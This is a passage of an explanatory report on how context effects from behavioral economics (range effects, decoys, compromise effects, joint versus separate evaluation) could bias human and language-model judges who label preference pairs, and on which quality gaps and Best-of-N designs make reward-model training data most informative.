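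Mellers and Cooke (1994) found range effects even when the numbers had a clear meaning, such as an apartment's distance from campus. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* describes an experiment of this type in which people rated apartments by rent and commuting time. Commutes ranged from 10 to 26 minutes in one condition and from 1 to 50 in the other. The difference between 10 and 26 minutes had less effect on ratings in the second condition, where it covered only a third of the range, than in the first, where it covered all of it.

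*The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* (1996) used choices as well as ratings, since ratings might change only because people stretch the scale to fit the items they see. One context combined a narrow range of rents with a wide range of distances from campus, and the other did the reverse. Preferences between the same two apartments reversed from one context to the other, even when the task stayed the same. Context and task together had a large effect. Among 25 apartments that appeared in all four conditions, the one closest to campus, which was also the most expensive, ranged from the 28th to the 80th percentile of people's preferences.

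Baron's follow-up is especially relevant to preference pairs because it compared ratings with pairwise judgments. Participants imagined buying audio or video equipment that cost less at more distant stores. Each screen showed two purchases that set the range and two others that served as the test. In one condition, prices ran from $100 to $120 and travel times from 0 to 120 minutes. In the other, prices ran from $80 to $120 and travel times from 60 to 120 minutes.

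The range of prices affected people's judgments when they rated each purchase separately on a nine-point scale. They favored the cheaper test purchase by 0.30 points when prices varied little, and the closer one by 0.34 points when prices varied a lot. When they compared the two test purchases directly, the range had no significant effect (*t* = 0.94, against 4.67 for the ratings). Baron suggests that someone who has just given a very low price a high rating feels obliged to give a less impressive price a lower one, whereas a direct comparison involves only two items.

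This result is reassuring for pairwise labels, but it covers only local changes in range. Every participant saw both conditions in random order over 56 screens, so everyone saw the same prices and travel times overall. The 1996 study varied the whole context and did find reversals in choices. A judge might ignore the previous pair but still respond to the range of responses seen over a session.

The size of the amounts can also change a trade-off, and experimenters often change the size and the range together. Baron asked how much people would pay to save travel time by shopping at a store 30 minutes away instead of a more distant one. Their answers implied a higher value per hour when they were buying a television than when they were buying a CD player at a third of the price. Bushong and colleagues found that 73% of people would take a 30-minute detour to save $25 on $100 headphones, but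 only 48% would do so for a $1,000 laptop. An extra error might similarly seem less serious in a long answer than in a short one, whatever the range of errors across the pool.

### Purchases and work contracts

More recent experiments directly test focusing against relative thinking. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory. Price increases that widened the range of prices led people to buy more, as relative thinking predicts. In the fitted model, adding an option that should have been irrelevant raises the amount the average participant would pay by about 17%.

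Adding a single option changes the average as well as the range, so Bushong and colleagues designed experiments that kept the averages fixed. In one, people imagined going to buy a phone. One group expected to pay $490 to $510 and spend 5 to 55 minutes at the store, and the other expected to pay $190 to $810 and spend 15 to 45 minutes. Everyone then learned that the phone cost $500 and that a 15-minute survey would save them $5. In the group that expected a narrow range of prices, 58% said they would fill out the survey, compared with 44% in the other group. Both groups got the same offer, so the difference came from the ranges they had expected.

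Their second experiment involved real work. Participants ranked four contracts for counting symbols in images. Two were the same for everyone, paying $2.20 for 14 images and $2.80 for 18. The other two widened the range of work to between 2 and 30 images for one group, and the range of pay to between $0.50 and $4.50 for the other. If people think in relative terms, a wide range of pay should make the extra 60 cents seem smaller and lead more of them to prefer the contract with less work. The share who preferred that contract was 10.8 percentage points higher in the group with the wide range of pay.

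In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with about 400 people per group. The fixed contracts offered £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images and £2.70 for 12. To make the choice more complex, a second version with four attributes added codes to translate and minutes to wait, with the same ranges for both groups. In a third version with two attributes, participants could earn a 50-pence bonus by submitting their rankings within 30 seconds. The table shows how many people preferred the fixed contract with lower pay and fewer images.

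| Experiment | Attributes | Wide range of work | Wide range of pay | Theory it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bushong and colleagues | 2 | about 54% | about 65% | Relative thinking |
| Bondi and colleagues | 2 | 48.1% | 47.3% | Neither |
| Bondi and colleagues, time pressure | 2 | 59.1% | 49.6% | Focusing |
| Bondi and colleagues | 4 | 43.4% | 30.5% | Focusing |

With four attributes, a wide range of pay made people put more weight on pay. The effect was 12.9 points, equivalent to a change of 0.56 in the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores, which would turn an even split into 64% against 36%.

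The evidence that complexity matters is stronger than the evidence that time pressure does. The p-value for the increase in the effect from two attributes to four is 0.01, compared with 0.08 for time pressure. Bondi and colleagues also added the time-pressure experiment after seeing the first results, although they preregistered it. Both findings depend on very similar contracts, so they may not apply equally to other kinds of choice.

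The failure to reproduce relative thinking with two attributes is harder to explain. Participants ranked the contracts faster in the original experiment (a median of 19 seconds, compared with 35 in the repetition), but speed alone can't explain the original result, because hurrying people moved their choices toward focusing. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the larger amounts of work in the original contracts, or a different mix of participants, may have contributed.

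Experiments on money paid over time also support focusing when there are many attributes. *Differences Attract* (Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström, 2021) treated each payment date as an attribute. People chose a payment plan more often when added options widened the range of payments on the date where that plan had its advantage. According to Bondi and colleagues, the effect weakened when people saw numbers instead of graphs or had to wait before answering. Both changes probably made people rely less on what stood out.

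Bondi and colleagues propose that both effects occur. People first choose which attributes to consider, favoring those with wide ranges, and then judge each difference relative to its attribute's range. An attribute's overall weight is the product of a focusing weight that rises with its range and a relative-thinking weight that falls with it. With only two attributes, people can consider both, so the second step may dominate, but with more they may neglect those that vary little. This explanation fits most of the results but does not yet predict how many attributes it takes for the effect of a wider range to reverse.

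### Attributes that are hard to judge on their own

A range may also affect some attributes more than others. *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect* (Yeung and Soman, 2005) reports an experiment in which people compared handheld computers while the researchers widened the ranges of price and quality together. All participants saw screen size, memory and a complicated installment plan. Some also saw a single quality rating, some a single effective price, some both and some neither. The two computers being compared stayed the same, and participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the cheaper one) to 9 (definitely the more expensive one).

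| Information that made an attribute easier to judge | Preference with narrow ranges | Preference with wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Effective price only | 6.27 | 4.53 |
| Quality rating only | 4.73 | 6.27 |
| Both | 6.00 | 6.13 |
| Neither | 6.20 | 6.13 |

When the ranges widened, preferences moved toward the computer that was better on the attribute that was easier to judge, because the difference on the harder attribute seemed to shrink while the difference on the easier one hardly seemed to change. The study had only about 15 people per group, but Yeung and Soman report that they replicated the results with simple choices. It remains puzzling that when both attributes were hard to judge, neither difference seemed significantly smaller in the wider range.

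Research on people with different levels of experience supports the same conclusion. According to Baron's review, Lynch and colleagues (1991) mostly found no range effects for hypothetical car purchases, but did find them in one study of novice buyers. Someone who doesn't know what a number means has more reason to interpret it by looking at the other options.

Such a judge may be learning from the range rather than being misled by it. Someone who has never seen a good explanation of a tax rule could reasonably think less of a mediocre one after learning from an excellent one what is possible. Bushong and colleagues accept that this kind of inference matters in some situations but doubt that it explains most range effects. They note that Mellers and Cooke found range effects even for percentage scores, which everyone knows run from 0 to 100.

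### When changed estimates do not mean changed preferences

Researchers often compare weights or value curves fitted to different sets of choices, but these estimates can change even when people's preferences do not. Suppose the value of a sum of money is its square root, for gains and losses alike. The average value per unit is then 0.22 for a sum of 20 but only 0.16 for a sum of 40, so an analyst who assumes that each extra unit has a constant value will find a lower weight in the wider range. If gains run up to 40 and losses up to 20, losses appear to count about 1.4 times as much as gains. If the ranges are swapped, the same preferences make losses appear to count only 0.7 times as much.

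A dispute about loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain, raised much the same question. Walasek and Stewart (2015) asked people to accept or reject gambles with an even chance of a gain or a loss, and varied the ranges of both. Their estimates showed loss aversion when gains had the wider range, none when the ranges were equal, and the reverse when losses had the wider range. André and de Langhe (2021) objected that people in different conditions had judged different gambles, and found no evidence of the reversal once they allowed for this. Walasek and colleagues replied that the ranges did affect which gambles people accepted, but agreed that the estimated ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains is not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

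A similar argument concerns the shape of the value curve. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015) changed how often small and large amounts appeared in choices between gambles, and the curves they fitted changed shape. They took this as evidence that people have no stable curve and construct values from the amounts they encounter. Alempaki, Stewart and colleagues (2019) reproduced the changed curves in new experiments but questioned whether the curves show changed preferences.

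The work-contract experiments and Baron's follow-up largely avoid this problem because they compare judgments of the same options in different contexts, but comparisons of weights fitted to two preference datasets do not. If the first hundred extra words improve an answer more than the next hundred, a dataset with a wide range of lengths will give a lower average weight per word. This would look exactly like relative thinking, even if no judge paid attention to the range. Omitted attributes and differences in label noise can also change the estimates, so a change in fitted weights is weak evidence that judges changed their trade-offs.

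### Applying the results to model responses

None of these experiments asked anyone to judge model responses, so we can only infer how they apply to preference data. Model responses differ on many attributes at once, so comparing them is more like choosing between the four-attribute contracts than trading off price and quality. Judges who label quickly may also resemble the participants who were racing for a bonus. Both similarities suggest focusing. In a pool where accuracy varied far more than anything else, accuracy would already decide many comparisons because of its spread, and focusing would lead judges to give it extra weight as well.

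But attributes such as warmth or depth have no natural units, and the experiment with handheld computers suggests that a wider range makes differences on such attributes seem smaller. A judge can see at a glance that one answer is twice as long as another, but judging which gives better advice takes knowledge and effort. If a pool becomes more varied in every respect, judges might therefore rely more on length, which would work against the benefit of showing them larger differences in the quality of advice. The experiments do not establish which effect would be stronger.

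Session-wide range effects also depend on the judge's memory of earlier pairs. People who label hundreds of pairs in a session could form an impression of the usual range, as the apartment studies suggest. A language model that receives each pair in a separate prompt can't see earlier pairs, so it should show no such effect. It could still favor concentrated advantages within one pair, or react to example responses in its prompt.

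The design of the work-contract experiments would work well for a direct test. Researchers could choose pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other better formatted, and show them to two groups of judges. One group would also see pairs that vary widely in accuracy, while the other would see pairs that vary widely in formatting. Average accuracy and formatting would have to be the same for both groups. Any difference between the groups' verdicts on the shared pairs would show how much the surrounding range affects judgments, without fitting weights to different data. Such a test needs a fairly large sample. Bondi and colleagues chose groups of 400 people, each ranking one set of contracts, to detect an effect as large as the 10.8 points found earlier.

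## Can other responses on the screen change the verdict between two?

A judge who prefers response A to response B may change sides when a third response appears next to them. Most models of choice rule this out by assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this assumption, as Chernev explains in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice* (2004), the preference between two options does not depend on whether others are present. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets has this property. It gives the chance of choosing response *i* from a set *S* as

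$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{r_k}}$$

The ratio of A's chance of being chosen to B's is then $e^{r_A - r_B}$, which doesn't depend on any other response. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B alone, it should also get 60% of the votes that go to either of them in a set of four or ten responses.

That ratio can change even when no judge changes their mind. Suppose half the judges want the most accurate response and half want the shortest, so A and B get 50% each. If someone adds a near-copy of A, A's supporters split evenly between the two, and the shares become 25%, 25% and 50%. B now gets twice as many votes as A. A stricter test is regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. Any population of judges with fixed preferences satisfies it, however much they disagree, because a new response can only take votes away from the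 others. If a response gains votes when another is added, some judges' preferences must depend on which other responses are shown.

### Decoys and compromises

Suppose a judge scores responses from 0 to 10 for accuracy and brevity and cares equally about a point of either.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 12 |

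A and B tie when compared alone. C is worse than A in both respects but more accurate than B. A response like C, which is worse in every respect than one of the others but not than another, is called a decoy. Adding C tends to draw choices toward A, which is called the decoy effect or attraction effect. D isn't clearly worse than any other response, but adding it makes A the middle option. The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it is in the middle.

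Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, first demonstrated the decoy effect. They asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants and other products, each described by two numbers. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40 was worse than the first but cheaper than the second. Across all the products, adding a decoy raised the share of the option it was meant to help by 9.2 percentage points, although hardly anyone chose the decoy. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without decoys, that share differed by only three points. The researchers think many of them repeated their earlier choices.

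Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted and found the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often when it is in the middle of the set. In choices by 372 students, being in the middle raised an option's share by 17.5 percentage points on average. The increase was significant in nine of 11 cases, though in one of those nine only at the 10% level. An option that students could see but not choose could also affect their choices. One calculator battery got 66% of choices when an unavailable battery put it in the middle, and 40% otherwise.

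Simonson explains both effects by proposing that people who can't decide which attribute matters more look for a choice they can defend. They can defend choosing A by saying it is better than C, whatever they think of brevity. In line with this, the decoy effect was 17 points stronger among students who expected their class to evaluate their choices, though the compromise effect was hardly any stronger. Decoys might therefore have more influence in labeling projects that ask judges to justify their verdicts.

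The compromise effect may also reflect a sensible inference. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* (Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan, 2004) describes an account in which people are unsure what they want in absolute terms but know how their tastes compare with other people's, so they use the options offered to work out what is normal. A judge who doesn't know how long an answer about mortgages should be could reasonably take the middle-length answer of three as typical.

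### How comparisons with a third response break a tie

In *Context-Dependent Preferences*, Tversky and Simonson (1993) model an option's value as the sum of two parts. The first depends on the attribute weights, which options seen earlier can shift. The second depends on how the option compares with each of the others now on offer.

A toy version of the second part is enough to produce both effects. It scores a response by adding the points by which it leads each rival and subtracting twice the points by which it trails, since people tend to mind a disadvantage more than they enjoy an equal advantage. With only A and B on the screen, each leads by 2 and trails by 2, so both score 2 − 4 = −2.

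| Responses shown | A's total | B's total | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| A, B, D | −4 | −6 | 2 |
| A, B, C, D | −2 | −5 | 3 |

C helps A because A beats C on both attributes, while B trails C on accuracy. D hurts both A and B, but it hurts B more because B is further from D and so has larger disadvantages.

A response that is much worse than everything else doesn't change the verdict between A and B here. For example, one with 3 points on each attribute would add 6 to both. A wide quality spread therefore doesn't create a decoy effect by itself. The effect needs a response that is clearly worse than one candidate but not clearly worse than the other, such as a slightly flawed version of A. Repeated sampling from one model could easily produce such a response.

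### Do decoys work by widening a range?

Adding C also widens the range of brevity scores from 2 points to 3. Under relative thinking, described in the previous section, this would make A's two-point disadvantage on brevity seem smaller, which could explain the decoy effect without any comparisons between individual responses. If so, a decoy that widens the range further should help A more. But in the study by Huber and colleagues, moderate and extreme extensions of the range both added 13 points, and the researchers concluded that range alone could not explain the effect.

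Daviet and Webb's double-decoy experiment tests the range account more directly. In the example, the second decoy could be a response E with 5 points for accuracy and 6 for brevity. A, B and C already span 5 to 7 on accuracy and 4 to 7 on brevity, so E changes neither range. If decoys worked only through ranges, A would keep its advantage over B. In the toy model, E adds 1 to B's total and nothing to A's, which erases A's lead. Daviet and Webb found that the target's relative share fell, which is consistent with the toy model.

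Daviet and Webb got better predictions from a model that Landry and Webb had set out in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019). It values an option *x* in a set *X* as

$$V(x; X) = \sum_{n} \sum_{y \in X \setminus x} \frac{x_n}{x_n + y_n}$$

where *x*ₙ and *y*ₙ are the values of attribute *n* for the two options. Each comparison involves only two options at a time, and a given lead counts for less when both values are large. For example, 5 against 3 gives 0.63, while 9 against 7 gives 0.56. In the example above, the formula gives A a slight lead over B when either C or D joins them. It predicted choices better than both range weighting and the standard model with fixed weights, including choices the researchers had not used to fit it.

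Castillo (2019), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, reached a similar conclusion with gambles for real money. Each of 207 people made 28 choices, most of them between a safer gamble and a riskier one with a larger prize. Ordinary decoys produced the attraction effect, and decoys that doubled the range of an attribute did not produce a significantly stronger one. When a decoy doubled the range but was worse than both main gambles, the effect disappeared or reversed. Some people then moved toward the gamble that was better on the attribute with the wider range, which fits focusing rather than relative thinking. However, a 1995 meta-analysis that Castillo cites found stronger decoy effects when decoys stretched the range more.

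### How well do the effects replicate?

The main dispute is whether decoys matter when people see real products instead of tables of numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies and sorts them by how people learned about the options.

| How people learned about the attributes | Studies with a significant decoy effect |
|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4 of 5 |
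| Numbers with a picture or description | 2 of 5 |
| At least one attribute seen, tasted or described without numbers | 0 of 27 |

Some of the studies changed only how the options were presented. In one, people chose between televisions described by price and picture quality. When picture quality was shown as a number, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When it was shown as a sample image, adding the decoy lowered the target's share from 53% to 35%. A repeat with about 4,000 web users again found a decoy effect with numbers but no effect in either direction with images.

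Many of the 27 studies were individually too small to rule out a modest effect, but together they show no sign of one. In the 19 for which Frederick and colleagues tabulate shares, the target lost about six percentage points on average, the decoy took about six, and the rival's share hardly changed. We would expect this if a few people liked the decoy and would otherwise have chosen the target, the option most like it.

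Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect is consistently reproducible when experimenters keep the main features of the original design, according to the summary in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024). This is compatible with the results of Frederick and colleagues, who also found the effect in nearly every study that used only numbers. The two groups disagree about how much the effect matters elsewhere. Valkanova and Yordanov also mention a 1999 hiring study in which a decoy worked even though people watched candidates on video, so the effect may not strictly require numbers.

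Later estimates are smaller than the early ones even when the options are numerical. Castillo describes the effect as roughly half what earlier studies had reported. The drop is even larger relative to a similar experiment from 1999, in which switches in the direction the decoys favored exceeded switches the other way by 24.1 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 in Castillo's. Adding a single decoy raised the share of the safer gamble by 5.3 points and that of the riskier one by only 1 point, which was not significant. Nearly half the participants made the same or almost the same choices wherever the decoy was.

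These results suggest that decoys have at most a small effect on human judges of model responses. Reading two explanations of a tax rule is more like tasting two drinks than comparing two quality ratings, and a judge may never notice that one answer is worse than another in every respect. Some projects ask judges to rate each response on several attributes first, which turns text into numbers. In similar tests by Frederick and colleagues, a small decoy effect appeared (34% to 41%) when people rated the television images before choosing, but none appeared when people first estimated the odds of gambles.

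### From a ranking of four to six pairs

A judge who sees only two responses, and remembers no others, has no third option to react to. Chernev argues that one of the two may still look like a compromise when attributes share a scale, as when an option rated 60 on both attributes appears next to one rated 70 and 50. In sets of three, people chose the middle option 44% of the time when no option had equal ratings, but only 21% when one of its neighbors did. Equal ratings could influence judges who see scores beside the responses, but ordinary text has no such ratings.

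Other responses can affect the verdict on a pair when judges see a larger set and developers split the result into pairs afterward. In Community Alignment, judges saw four responses at a time. If a judge only picks the best, the choice becomes three pairs, with the winner preferred to each of the others. A full ranking of four becomes six pairs. Splitting is harmless if independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, because A then ranks above B as often in a set of four as it beats B alone.

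The toy model shows what happens when it doesn't hold. Suppose each point of accuracy or brevity is worth 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a tenth of the comparison total is added to the result. In the set of four, A scores 6 − 0.2 = 5.8, B and D score 5.5, and C scores 3.6.

| Pair | First response wins when judged alone | First response ranks higher in the set of four |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 57% |
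| A and D | 50% | 57% |
| B and D | 50% | 50% |
| A and C | 83% | 90% |
| B and C | 83% | 87% |
| D and C | 83% | 87% |

The seven-point shift for A and B is slightly smaller than the average effect in the original decoy experiment. Once developers split the ranking into pairs, the record for A and B no longer includes C or D. A reward model trained on it will score A above B, and an analyst who looks only at this pair will conclude that accuracy matters more than brevity. The pair A and D suggests the opposite, because A is the briefer response in that pair. The judge values both attributes equally and is reacting to A's position in the set.

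The Bradley–Terry model's fit to these pairs would not reveal the problem. If the judge ranks the responses by repeatedly picking the best one left, and the four scores stay the same throughout, the scores 5.8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.6 reproduce every figure in the last column exactly. Detecting the effect would require showing the judge A and B alone or in a different set.

Splitting also makes a dataset look more informative than it is. The six pairs come from a single ranking, so misreading A can make up to three labels wrong. The pairs also can't form a cycle, whereas six separate judgments could have A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

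A dataset that keeps the whole set with each choice allows researchers to estimate these influences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, present a neural network that builds on this breakdown of response *j*'s value in a set *S*:

$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \dots$$

The first term is the response's own value, the second covers the influence of each of the other responses individually, and the third covers the influence of each pair of other responses. A decoy effect appears as a positive *v*_A({C}), and a compromise effect as a positive *v*_A({B, D}). If developers keep only the separated pairs, nobody can estimate these terms.

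A response outside the pair can also affect the verdict if the judge remembers it. A judge who has just compared A with C may still have C in mind when B appears, and Simonson's unavailable batteries show that an option can affect a choice even when it can't be chosen. This carryover seems most likely when one person labels several pairs from the same prompt in a row, because responses to an unrelated earlier prompt are much harder to compare with the current ones.

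### Judging one response or two

Seeing two responses instead of one also changes which attributes count. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments in which people saw options either side by side (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). In one experiment, people said how much they would pay a programmer. The first candidate had written 70 programs in a specialized language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The second had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the first slightly more, $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only the first offered $26,800, while those who saw only the second offered $32,700.

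Hsee and colleagues' explanation is that some attributes are harder to judge on their own than others. Students know what a grade average of 4.9 means, but they can't tell whether 70 programs is a lot until they see someone with 10. Attributes that are hard to judge alone therefore count for more in joint evaluation. The researchers tested this with two CD players, one with lower sound distortion and one with room for more discs. Few people know what a distortion figure of 0.01% means.

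| Information about distortion | How people saw the players | Lower distortion | More discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Together | $228 | $204 |
| None | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Typical range given | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Typical range given | Separately | $222 | $177 |

When people knew the typical range, they could judge distortion without a second player to compare, and the reversal disappeared.

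Accuracy and completeness are often hard to judge in a single model response. A judge may not notice that an answer about a medicine leaves out a drug interaction until another answer mentions it, whereas a friendly tone or a messy layout is obvious at once. Pairwise labels should therefore reflect accuracy and completeness more than separate ratings do. When developers form pairs from scores given to one response at a time, the resulting labels may differ from those the same judge would give in a direct comparison.

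Neither joint nor separate evaluation is correct for every purpose. People who use a chatbot usually see one answer, so pairwise labels can reward differences that users would never notice. This is useful when a response omits a drug interaction, because the omission can harm someone who doesn't notice it. It is less clear that training should reward a slightly more elegant phrase. Separate evaluation also becomes partly joint over a session, as Hsee and colleagues point out, because people compare the current option with earlier ones they recall.

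### Do language models show the same effects?

Language models also serve as judges, and researchers have adapted the classic experiments for them. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had models choose between products such as phones and frying pans, with and without a decoy. They measured how much the decoy changed how often a model chose the target, so positive values match the human effect. They tested models before and after training to follow instructions.

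| Model family | Decoy for the more expensive product, before and after | Decoy for the cheaper product, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci and DaVinci-003) | −0.15, −0.02 | −0.17, 0.08 |
| T5 | 0.02, −0.18 | −0.15, 0.20 |
| Mistral | 0.03, 0.24 | −0.05, −0.03 |

The scores rose in five of the six comparisons, which somewhat supports the researchers' view that this training makes models more prone to human-like biases. But half of the scores after training are still negative, meaning the decoy made its target less popular. Their evidence is much more consistent for the other two biases they tested.

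Valkanova and Yordanov found a clearer effect in hiring decisions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one prompt, the models chose between two nurses. The first had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the second had six and three. Adding a decoy with two years and five, worse than the first nurse on both, made both models choose the first nurse more often. The effect appeared for all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, and adding a warning about decoys to the prompt did not remove it. Adding a candidate who was worse than both of the others had little influence. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, favoring whichever candidate had the most balanced qualifications.

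The order of the candidates also strongly affected the models' choices, so the researchers averaged over all six possible orders. A developer who shows a model four responses in a fixed order and asks it to rank them couldn't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the other responses. The hiring prompts also described candidates by two neat numbers or degrees, the format in which decoys work best on people, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would judge four long answers.

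All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current judges may behave differently. Work on simulated consumers gives one reason to expect weaker effects. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models given each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, the models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they imitated. The models were also too rational, one of five distortions the paper identified. If this extends to choices among several options, a simulated judge would react to decoys less than a person does, and the other responses in a set would have different effects on pairs taken from human rankings and pairs taken from model rankings.

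## How large a quality gap teaches a model most?

Even a judge who has fixed attribute weights and sees only the two responses being compared reveals more about those weights in some pairs than in others. The verdict is close to a coin flip when the responses are nearly equal and easy to predict when one is far better, so both kinds of pair reveal little. The most useful gap is somewhere in between, but its size depends on what the pairs are supposed to teach.

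### How much one label reveals

Suppose two responses differ on one attribute by a known amount *d*, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with weight *w* on that attribute. The gap in score is then *t* = *wd*, and the judge prefers the response with more of the attribute with probability *p* = σ(*t*). Statisticians measure what a label reveals about *w* by its Fisher information:

$$I(w) = d^2\,p(1-p) = \frac{t^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

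Information from separate labels adds up, and with many labels the standard error of the estimated weight is one divided by the square root of the total information. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest for an even split and shrinks as the verdict becomes predictable. The factor *d*² grows with the difference, because a wider difference makes a given weight easier to detect. Their product peaks when *t*(2*p* − 1) = 2, at a score gap of about 2.4 and a win rate of about 92%.

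| Score gap *t* | Chance that the better response wins | *t*²*p*(1 − *p*) | Labels needed for a standard error of 10% of *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 | 10,100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 4,700 |

Near-ties are better for estimating the score gap itself. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a paper on how careless judging limits what comparisons can teach, shows that the information a label carries about the gap is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so it is greatest at an even split. To estimate a weight, however, we divide the estimated gap by *d*, so the same error in the gap matters less when *d* is large. The paper also shows that labels on a single pair can't distinguish a wide gap from a consistent judge, because both make the verdict more predictable in the same way.

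The best gap is 2.4 only if the judge behaves exactly as the model assumes. If careless mistakes flip 5% of labels, the best gap falls to about 2, and a label at a gap of 4 loses three-quarters of its information. When the worse response wins at such a large gap, the most likely explanation is now a careless mistake, which gives no information about the weight.

The calculation also ignores every other attribute. If a difference in accuracy makes the verdict 92% certain, the pair reveals less than a third as much about the judge's weight on formatting as an evenly matched pair with the same difference in formatting. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) extends the calculation to many features at once, which favors pairs that differ widely in their features but still have an uncertain winner. However, Fisher information measures only the precision of an estimate, so it can't detect omitted-variable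 bias.

### What Best-of-N pairs teach a reward model

Developers seldom know the score gaps in advance, and many use Best-of-N instead. Pukdee and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns from the resulting pairs. In their simplest case, the preferred response is the best of N draws from a pool, and the rejected one is drawn independently from the same pool. Because of this independence, the fitted score is the logarithm of a response's frequency among preferred responses divided by its frequency among rejected ones, as described earlier.

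Suppose the pool is continuous, and let *F* be the share of it that a response beats. That response is the best of N if the other N − 1 draws are all worse, which happens with probability *F* to the power N − 1. The learned margin between two responses *y* and *y*′ is therefore

$$r(y) - r(y') = (N-1)\,\ln\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

With N = 4, the margin between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 3 ln(0.9/0.5) = 1.76. If the worse response is at the 30th percentile, the margin rises to 3.30. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N draws, the margin has a second term, (N − 1) ln[(1 − *F*(*y*′))/(1 − *F*(*y*))].

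| Percentiles compared | N = 4, random rejected response | N = 8, random rejected response | N = 4, worst-of-4 rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th and 50th | 1.76 | 4.11 | 6.59 |
| 90th and 30th | 3.30 | 7.69 | 9.13 |
| 99th and 90th | 0.29 | 0.67 | 7.19 |

These margins depend on how much of the pool lies between the two responses, which Pukdee and colleagues call the between mass. They don't depend on how much better the judge thinks one response is, because the judge in this analysis always identifies the best candidate. A pool of almost equally good answers therefore produces the same margins as a pool that runs from excellent to dreadful, so the learned margin does not measure strength of preference.

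In practice, both responses in a pair usually come from the same N candidates. The preferred response is then always the better one, so the training loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and only the limits of the reward model stop the scores from growing indefinitely. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores are bounded, the learned margins approach those of the independent case as N increases. The margins converge much faster when the rejected response is the worst of the set than when it is random.

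### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

A larger N widens every margin, so small errors in the fitted scores are less likely to reverse the order of two responses. It also concentrates the comparisons on the best responses. Suppose five responses are equally common in the pool and the rejected response is an independent draw. With N = 2, 52% of the pairs include the top response, and 8% compare the third-best with the fourth-best. With N = 8, these shares are 87% and 0.4%.

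Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss by connectivity. For training pairs *P* and the test pairs *Q* that the reward model will face later, it is

$$\lambda(P,Q) = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

Here *f* and *g* are any two reward functions the model could learn, and Δ is the difference in score within a pair. If connectivity is low, two functions can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still disagree badly on the test pairs. The bound on accuracy improves with the square of N but worsens as connectivity falls, so the best N depends on how much data is available to reduce the remaining errors.

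An experiment with 16 artificial items showed the predicted reversal. With few pairs, a larger N gave better accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

Only half of this pattern held for real responses. Pukdee and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and an existing reward model to judge the answers. A larger N again helped when pairs were scarce. With more pairs, N = 2 did as well as larger N, but never better. The researchers suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs, unlike those in the artificial data, were not spread evenly over all possible comparisons.

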